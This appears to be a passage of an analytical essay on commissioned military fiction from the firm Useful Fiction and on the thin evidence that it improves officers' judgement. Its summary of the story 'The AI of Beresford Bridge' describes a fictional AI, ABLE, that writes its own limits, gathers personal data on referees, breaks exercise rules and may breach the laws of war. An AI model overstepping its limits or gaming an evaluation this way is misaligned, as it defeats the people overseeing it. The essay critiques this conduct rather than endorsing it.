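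The firm did something similar for Corona, the US Air Force's most senior leadership meeting. It used the chief of staff's goals to create fictional documents from 25 years in the future, including a speech for the service's centenary and a recruiting poster, to illustrate "what success might look like". Such documents can make an aim clearer, but they have the same limits as the Australian story.

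In 2024 the US Army requested a full-length novel, *Task Force Talon*, about multidomain warfare, which combines operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Useful Fiction has also written stories for the US Marine Corps' special operations command and the Pentagon's AI office.

### "The AI of Beresford Bridge"

The sharpest criticism of a client comes in a book for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm. *Stories From Tomorrow* (Singer and Cole, 2021) explains eight areas of technology, from quantum computing to human enhancement, each with a factual introduction and a story. In the web edition (Dstl, 2023), the ministry disowns the views in the stories and refers readers elsewhere for its policy. This disclaimer makes it easier for a ministry to publish a story in which its own generals behave badly.

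"The AI of Beresford Bridge" is a conversation over tea between Major James Junod and his mentor, Brigadier Peter Telley. Junod has just commanded the enemy side in a British Army wargame that mixed real forces with simulated ones. The generals expected the wargame to test their new high-tech force but also to prove that ten years of reform had worked. Junod handed his whole side to ABLE, an AI that began as a creativity engine at an American video game studio and taught itself war, and it destroyed the Army's best force with humiliating speed.

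Telley describes what ABLE did. It put Corporal Tanya Ali, who was trained to haul machinery, in charge of a weapons company because it had detected an "affinity" for the role. She was brilliant, but ABLE can't explain the choice in terms a human would understand. It crashed its own drones into one another above a command post so that the wreckage fell too unpredictably for the air defences to track. It also collected personal data on everyone in the exercise, including the films Telley's wife likes, and built psychological profiles to predict what people would do. Junod let the AI write its own limits when the ones on his side became too restrictive.

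Telley accuses Junod of abdicating his responsibilities as a commander. Junod replies that delegating command "was itself a command decision". Telley tells him that "our way of warfare is not algorithmic anarchy" and that the Army will have to test and refine the system before it changes anything. Junod fears that the next surprise of this kind won't come in an exercise.

Readers can tell from the title whom to believe. In the preface, Singer and Cole explain that the British Army tried out new ideas for tanks in a 1934 exercise called the Battle of Beresford Bridge. Senior officers ignored the lessons, while the Germans studied them and went on to overrun much of Europe. Anyone who knows this will take Telley for another general who dismisses new ideas.

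He deserves to be taken more seriously. ABLE profiled the referees as well as its opponents, and a real war has no referees. A system that wins by changing the limits of a game may have found weaknesses in the game rather than in the enemy. Telley makes a similar point when he says that with so many rules broken, he can only judge the result a loss. He also thinks that ABLE may have broken the laws of war. Junod answers that the old rules no longer apply, but that would not be a defence for a commander on trial. The falling drones support Junod better, because that trick might work on a real command post, and the Army could test this by repeating it.

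Neither man considers letting ABLE propose moves for a human commander to accept or refuse. This is odd, because the story's introduction suggests that humans and machines may do better as a team and quotes the ministry's work on the subject.

The story is more openly critical than the Australian one, but its criticism also suits the client. Dstl develops new technology, and the story shows what happens when generals won't listen to the people who develop it. The preface likewise praises the "visionary" investment in research that gave Britain radar before the Second World War.

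In "The Measure of a Mind", also in the book, an AI system called ACRUX profiles a foreign chancellor, code-named CORPORAL, for the British government before a summit about a disputed border region. It concludes that he is incapable of keeping any commitment. He so closely resembles Hitler before the Munich agreement that readers know the AI must be right. The memo to the foreign secretary rates the findings at "98.7% fidelity" without explaining what the number measures, which a minister in a real crisis should want to know.

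In "Silent Skies", a swarm of attack drones and hijacked delivery drones kills more than 300 people in London, where an automated system manages the air traffic. One expert suggests that the system may have classed a few of the attackers as harmless and then made the same mistake with hundreds of others. A human controller might also misjudge a drone, but wouldn't repeat the error hundreds of times before anyone noticed.

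Useful Fiction cites as evidence of the book's success that Angela McLean, the ministry's chief scientific adviser, described the project as "enthralling and inspirational". Those words come from her introduction to the book, where she tells readers she is sure they will find the stories so.

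## Workshops at military schools and the evidence for the method

In Useful Fiction's workshops, officers do some of the inventing themselves instead of only reading a story Cole was commissioned to write. The firm says it has run dozens of these workshops for clients including NATO, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and a Syracuse University programme for US government executives.

### From lectures to the "writers' room"

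Most workshops last half a day, one day or two days, online or in person, according to Useful Fiction. Retired commanders, business executives, novelists and people who work in film, television and games give the talks. Past speakers include the writers of *Game of Thrones* and the director of the *Call of Duty* games. Participants then try a "writers' room", the television industry's term for a group that works out a plot together. They try to turn a problem that worries their own organisation into a story.

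The clearest description of this exercise comes from a client, Major General Andrew Roe, chief executive of the Defence Academy of the United Kingdom. In feedback on Useful Fiction's website, he wrote that participants built outlines, tore apart the central idea and brought it together in prose. Tearing the idea apart is probably the most valuable step. Officers who have to make a plot work will notice flaws that a briefing slide can hide, such as an enemy who does something stupid or a radio that works too conveniently.

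The firm also aims to identify the stories an organisation needs to tell and new ways to reach its most important audiences, which is closer to publicity. An officer learning to sell a plan has good reason to leave out its weak points, which an officer testing the plan would look for.

Meredith Roaten's *Telling Tales* describes the course for the Joint Special Operations University, which educates US special operations forces, and the experience of the university's president, Ike Wilson, a retired Army colonel. He had written policy papers, monographs and a book, but thought of himself as a scholarly and technical writer and wasn't sure how he would do. After three days with people who had worked on *The Mandalorian* and *Band of Brothers*, he felt ready to tell the story of modernised special operations forces in fiction. Someone else, who attended a workshop for US Special Operations Command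 that may have been the same course, called it one of the best development programmes in a career of more than 18 years.

Wilson ran the school that hosted the course, so he wasn't an independent judge of it. His remark shows that he gained confidence, but Useful Fiction's workshop pages include nothing that he or anyone else wrote during the sessions.

Blue Horizons is a US Air Force programme that studies future competition and its implications for strategy. Air University's *USAF Center for Strategy & Technology Articles* puts its intake at 16 or 17 officers, chosen from the incoming classes of the service's staff and war colleges. Useful Fiction built one- and two-day courses for the programme. The speakers included a venture capitalist, a corporate futurist, a former head of US Special Operations Command, the head of Australian military officer training and the team behind *The Walking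 Dead*. The officers then did exercises in "story concept creation" based on real Air Force concerns.

The host's own account, Air University's *Blue Horizon’s embraces Useful Fiction™*, describes participants writing stories but gives only the concept for one, about a maid named Amelia who operates drones. According to the account, the character helped officers explore "the human and technological dynamics of future warfare". A maid is a promising choice because military plans rarely include cleaners. But Air University doesn't print the story, name its author or explain what Amelia does with the drones. It appears to have taken the example from an article by Charlie McCann in *1843*, the Economist's magazine.

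The programme's director, Drew Wagstaff, called the content "thoroughly engaging" and recommended it to anyone who wanted more creative and passionate students. Air University wrote that such collaborations were already having an impact at the highest levels, citing some authors' briefings to the White House. Those briefings show that professional writers have access to officials, but they do not show what the officers learned.

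The Krulak Center's *Destination Unknown III*, an illustrated anthology from Marine Corps University, is a better source of finished stories by officers. Cole mentored its contributors in writing and storytelling. An Army lieutenant colonel and two Marine majors wrote one of the stories, "Just the FACTs", and a cadet wrote another. A mentor can ask for a second draft, which is hard to do in a two-day course, and outsiders can judge the finished stories.

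Useful Fiction also sells "AI: What Leaders Need to Know", a course that teaches directly about basic AI tools, what AI is good for, security, privacy, ethics and the future of the technology. The syllabus contains no story-writing, although the novelist Ken Liu spoke when US Southern Command took the course in 2024, according to captions on a Useful Fiction events page. The organiser of a session for the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency summed up the feedback as "Rave reviews. I thought it was great." A short quiz before and after would have been better evidence, and easy to arrange, because many of the questions in such a course have right answers. Those answers also go out of date quickly, so what a leader learned in 2024 about the limits of AI would be a poor guide now.

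### The academies and "Underbelly"

On 10 September 2021, Cole and Singer spoke to cadets and staff at the US Air Force Academy, at a symposium called Breaking America. *Top authors promote creative thinking at Academy, Homeland Defense Institute symposium* (Vaughn, 2021) reports that the day closed with a writing exercise. The host, William Miller, who ran training and wargames for the commands that defend North America, said people there needed "to have an imagination" and to force themselves to think about what could happen. His remarks explain why he wanted the event but don't show what the cadets got from it.

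In *FICINT and Warfighting Assumptions*, the novelist and retired naval aviator George Galdorisi (2023) described a Useful Fiction event at the academy with hundreds of cadets and scores of officers. It was apparently a later event, since someone who asked him a question mentioned the war in Ukraine. He suggested that the cadets write a novel in their heads with themselves as the enemy, and work out which American weaknesses they would attack. This is good advice, and cadets can follow it without literary talent.

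Cole spoke at West Point on 9 April 2025 about how "strategic narratives" can help to form strategy. His host was the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the academy. Cole has been connected with it since at least 2016, when he was a non-resident fellow. The institute published two of his stories, "Discards" and "Underbelly", but there is no sign that anyone commissioned either. Task & Purpose reprinted "Underbelly" with Cole's permission and a copyright notice in his name, so it is best to treat the story as his own work.

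*Discards* (Cole, 2016) is about the usefulness of battlefield technology and what happens to it, and to people, after a war. The institute's summary doesn't mention AI, but the question of what happens after a war also applies to weapons that can stay active for years until a target appears.

AI plays a larger part in *Underbelly*, which the Modern War Institute published in January 2017. In the story, the United States has withdrawn its land forces from Europe, and Russia is taking over the Baltic states. A British general, Hugh Fessenden, runs the response from a country pub because he can't trust the defence networks. He has sent Lieutenant Wendy Mills to Vilnius to plug a device into an internet hub. Four small drones follow her across the rooftops, guided by an algorithm "and occasional commands from Mills". Each carries a two-pound explosive charge and adjusts the blast to the type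 of target it detects.

Ludmilla Petrovka, a 72-year-old Russian agent sitting at a bus stop with a shopping bag, spots Mills and calls in two vehicles full of special forces. A drone stops in front of Petrovka, pulses a faint blue light and explodes. Two more drones hit the commandos with shrapnel. Mills has been looking at her phone, and Cole never reveals whether she or the software picked these targets.

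The gap is serious because a camera would show Petrovka only as an old woman waiting for a bus. Readers know she is a spy only because Cole tells the scene from her point of view. Even Petrovka, with 52 years' experience, briefly wonders whether she has the wrong person. Officers discussing the story should ask what the drone detected and how many harmless people in Vilnius would have matched it. Back at the pub, an American aide predicts what Russian propaganda will do next and offers to show Fessenden the model. Fessenden, who is about to start a war based partly on such forecasts, says there is "no need" to see it.

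M. L. Cavanaugh, a US Army strategist, wrote an after-action review for the Modern War Institute that treated the fictional operation as real. He compared Fessenden's pub with real headquarters of 500 to 700 people, whose electronic signals make them easy to find, and asked whether such a tiny staff could run a campaign lasting months. The review is a documented and thoughtful use of a Cole story, but it doesn't mention the drones. Cavanaugh had objected to a planned 25 percent cut in Army headquarters, and he doesn't say whether the story changed his mind. If it had, that would be evidence that the story influenced at least one reader.

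Latvia's public broadcaster, LSM, which is nearer the story's fictional front, took it less seriously. Its teasing notice, *What's the latest buzzrep out of Vilnius*, describes the story as "a ripping yarn of acronyms, intel and a pub in the Cotswolds".

### What the testimonials amount to

Useful Fiction's two pages of testimonials contain nine different comments on its fiction events. Six express only satisfaction. For example, the commandant of a Royal Air Force leadership academy said the event "created a great energy", and a communications manager at Lockheed Martin found it "Fantastic and compelling." A seventh, from Colonel Mark Jacobsen of the US Air War College, is about the power of stories in general.

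The other two comments come closer to describing an effect. General Fenton of US Special Operations Command said the method "Allows us to look at problems in a completely different mindset", but he did not name one. Roe wrote that the workshop "changed the way participants might pitch ideas for decision makers". This is a specific claim about behaviour, though "might" weakens it and a better pitch does not mean a better idea. The shorter version of his comment on Useful Fiction's *Proven Impact* page omits that sentence but keeps the one about "very positive feedback".

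None of the nine comments describes an officer using a story from a workshop. The closest example comes from Useful Fiction's mentoring work, in which the firm helped a US Navy command write a strategy paper. The firm says the command successfully used the paper to shape senior leaders' understanding, but it doesn't name the command or quote any of the leaders.

The best anecdote about the fiction having an effect concerns *Ghost Fleet*. Cole and Singer wrote that an admiral yawned in a meeting of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and explained that the novel had kept him up. It had frightened him because one of its nightmare scenarios involved his own programme and had an endnote showing that it was real. A colleague said he would look into it, which eventually led to an investigation to fix the weakness. If this is accurate, the novel got a busy man to read an endnote at night, which a report might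 not have done. But the only account is Cole and Singer's own, and it doesn't identify the admirals, the programme or the weakness.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing officers who read a story with officers who read a report on the same subject, and the research that the firm cites does not make this comparison. In 2020, Cole and Singer wrote that "synthetic experiences" such as novels influence the public and policymakers at least as much as academic sources do. They quoted a 2017 article by J. Furman Daniel III and Paul Musgrave, which concluded from the reception of *Ghost Fleet* that the novel "may be more effective at converting readers" than conventional arguments. On its sales page, Useful Fiction makes a stronger claim, calling such experiences "actually even more powerful influencers".

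Persuading readers is also a strange measure of success for a planning tool, because they can be persuaded of a bad idea. The same problem limits the research on learning. The education site Learning & the Brain discusses a meta-analysis by Raymond Mar and colleagues, which pooled studies comparing stories with explanatory texts on outcomes such as memory. Even a large advantage for stories wouldn't show that they improve military judgement, because an officer can remember a plan without recognising that it is bad.

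A useful experiment would be fairly cheap. A staff college could randomly assign students to read a story, a report with the same facts, or both. The report would have to be short and well written, because otherwise the story might do better only because the report was dull. Some weeks later, the college would test what the students remembered and give them a new planning problem. Graders who didn't know what each student had read would count the weaknesses the student found and judge the student's decisions. The students would also estimate the chance of several futures, including the one in the story, and the college would compare their estimates with those of a panel of specialists.

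A second story in which the same technology fails would be worth adding. If each story moved its readers equally far in its own direction, the college would learn that fiction persuades officers whether or not its predictions are right. Workshops would need a separate trial, with half a class writing stories and the other half doing an ordinary scenario exercise on the same problem. Blue Horizons alone is too small for that trial, but the colleges that supply its students are large enough.

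### Gadgets, warnings and hidden assumptions

Will Slocombe (2021) argues in *Militaries plunder science fiction for technology ideas, but turn a blind eye* that military planners take the weapons from science fiction and ignore its warnings about society. He cites the novelist Frederik Pohl's remark that a good science fiction story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam". His main example is a British and German military report on human augmentation, which mentions suits inspired by science fiction but otherwise barely touches on the genre. He points out that augmented bodies in fiction often bring new inequalities and conflicts.

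Andrew Liptak, whose articles Slocombe had cited, replied in *The role of the military's science fiction*, "The opposite is true." He gave *Ghost Fleet* and *Burn-In* as examples of books that use technological and political trends to draw attention to worrying futures.

Liptak's answer describes the writers better than Slocombe's criticism does. *Burn-In* deals with inequality and lost jobs, and "Discern" centers on a rifle that can select its victims by ethnicity. Slocombe's criticism applies better to some of the readers. Cavanaugh's review supports both views. He asks what will sustain democracy once armies no longer need large numbers of citizens, which is the kind of social consequence Pohl meant by a traffic jam, but he does not discuss a machine that kills an old woman at a bus stop.

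A more damaging criticism comes from inside the Air Force. In 2023, Mark Jacobsen, then deputy director of Blue Horizons, reviewed *Ghost Fleet* and two other novels about a war between the United States and China in *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction*. He is not hostile to the method, since the firm's testimonials quote a Colonel Mark Jacobsen who is almost certainly the same man. He credited *Ghost Fleet* with making people take the possibility of such a war seriously, but called it "starkly astrategic". A vague "Directorate" has replaced the Chinese Communist Party, so the novel doesn't have to deal with the party's real aims. China occupies Hawaii, yet the risk of nuclear escalation is almost absent. The novel ends with a railgun hitting its target and treats that as enough to end the war.

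Jacobsen also found that all three books relied on "cyber magic", hacks that achieve far more than real ones could, and he thought the autonomous machines in one of them were just as unrealistic. The ban on vaporware doesn't prevent this. He worries more that fiction "smuggles in assumptions and theories" that readers would question in a report.

The usual defence of these books is that they are thought experiments. Jacobsen quotes Liptak's view that they give strategists "a framework for figuring out the next questions that need to be asked". Jacobsen accepts that a novel needn't get everything right, but notes that an author who gets it badly wrong can excuse the errors by saying it's only fiction. He argues that authors who want to influence policy should expect readers to examine their ideas as strictly as they would nonfiction. In *Looking for future wars*, Liptak called the review excellent.

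Jacobsen was writing about novels, but "Underbelly" has the same gap as *Ghost Fleet*. Fessenden's plan sends Polish troops into Russian territory at Kaliningrad and British cruise missiles against runways at Smolensk, and nobody mentions nuclear weapons. That is a large omission in a story about war with Russia, even for a short story.

### Why a vivid future can seem likely

Galdorisi gave the cadets a well-known lesson in plotting. "The king died, and then the queen died" is a story, whereas "the king died, and then the queen died of grief" is a plot. The second version is more satisfying because it has a cause, but it is also less likely, since the queen could have died of many other things. Every link that makes a plot more convincing is another thing that has to happen. If a story has five steps, and each has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about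 a 3% chance of happening. A reader who has just followed a sympathetic character through it may well put the chance much higher.

Jesse Andrews, who co-wrote the Pixar film *Luca*, told Scientific American, "When we say 'narrative,' all we are really saying is 'simplification.'" Simplification is useful when a general has ten minutes to learn about quantum computing, but it is a problem when the general must divide a budget among several threats and has read a story about only one of them.

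Successful predictions can make the method look more reliable than it is, so a fair assessment would also have to count the failed ones. Galdorisi says he foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine in *Fire and Ice*, one of his eight novels, and Air University's review of Cole and Singer's *Ghost Fleet* mentions a 1925 novel that was remarkably accurate about the Pacific war.

In *FICINT*, an episode of the Army War College podcast War Room, Cole said he wrote to better understand what lies ahead, not to predict it. The introduction to the Dstl anthology, on the UK government website, says its stories aren't meant to show the most likely future. These disclaimers are honest, but readers still have to guess how unlikely the events are. The disclaimers also fit poorly with the sales pitch in Useful Fiction's *Full Content for LLMs*, a text written for AI chatbots, where the firm promises fiction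 that "makes change feel possible and desirable".

Andrew Liptak's *How the US military uses sci-fi to imagine the future of war* describes *The Defence of Duffer's Drift*, a 1904 story in which a British lieutenant has to hold a river crossing. He dreams the battle six times, fails in different ways and learns from each mistake. Because the same problem leads to several outcomes, readers are less likely to see any one of them as inevitable. Commissioned stories could likewise show an AI working in one version and misidentifying its target in the next.

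### *Autonomous Gauntlet*

The practice has spread beyond Cole's clients. Galdorisi lists the Army's training command, the Naval War College and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center among the sponsors of fiction contests. In June 2026 the Australian Army's Battle Lab published a novella it had commissioned from Jack Silkstone, a thriller writer with a background in military intelligence.

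*Autonomous Gauntlet* (Silkstone, 2026) follows an Australian division fighting in the invented country of South Torbia. Lieutenant Amelia Mooney commands a new platoon of robots and drones. When she reports for duty, the operations officer thinks RAS, short for "robotics and autonomous systems", means "Recon and Surveillance". He sends her to guard an airfield and tells her to save her explanation for later. It is very believable that an army would waste expensive technology this way. The division's best anti-drone equipment is also far behind the front, because it is too delicate to withstand artillery fire. Silkstone is less interested in how the AI makes decisions. For example, a tank commander slaps a switch, and a machine gun on the roof starts shooting down drones by itself.

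In the foreword, Major General Ana Duncan writes that *Ghost Fleet* "influenced US capability debates" and that the new story is "not a prediction". She adds that it will have served its purpose if it leads "even one team to think differently about their readiness". That is a very low standard. The decision to commission the novella shows only that the Australian Army found Cole and Singer's example attractive, which is weak evidence for the method because armies copy one another's mistakes as well as their successes.

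The Battle Lab's discussion questions are better than most because an instructor can check the answers. The Battle Lab asks soldiers, in its recommendation on The Cove, the Army's professional education site, whether their section would have noticed the jamming sooner, when they last practised their counter-drone drill and what they would do if communications failed. The Army could give the novella to half its sections and a two-page summary of the same lessons to the other half, then measure how quickly each group responds when a drone next appears over an exercise.
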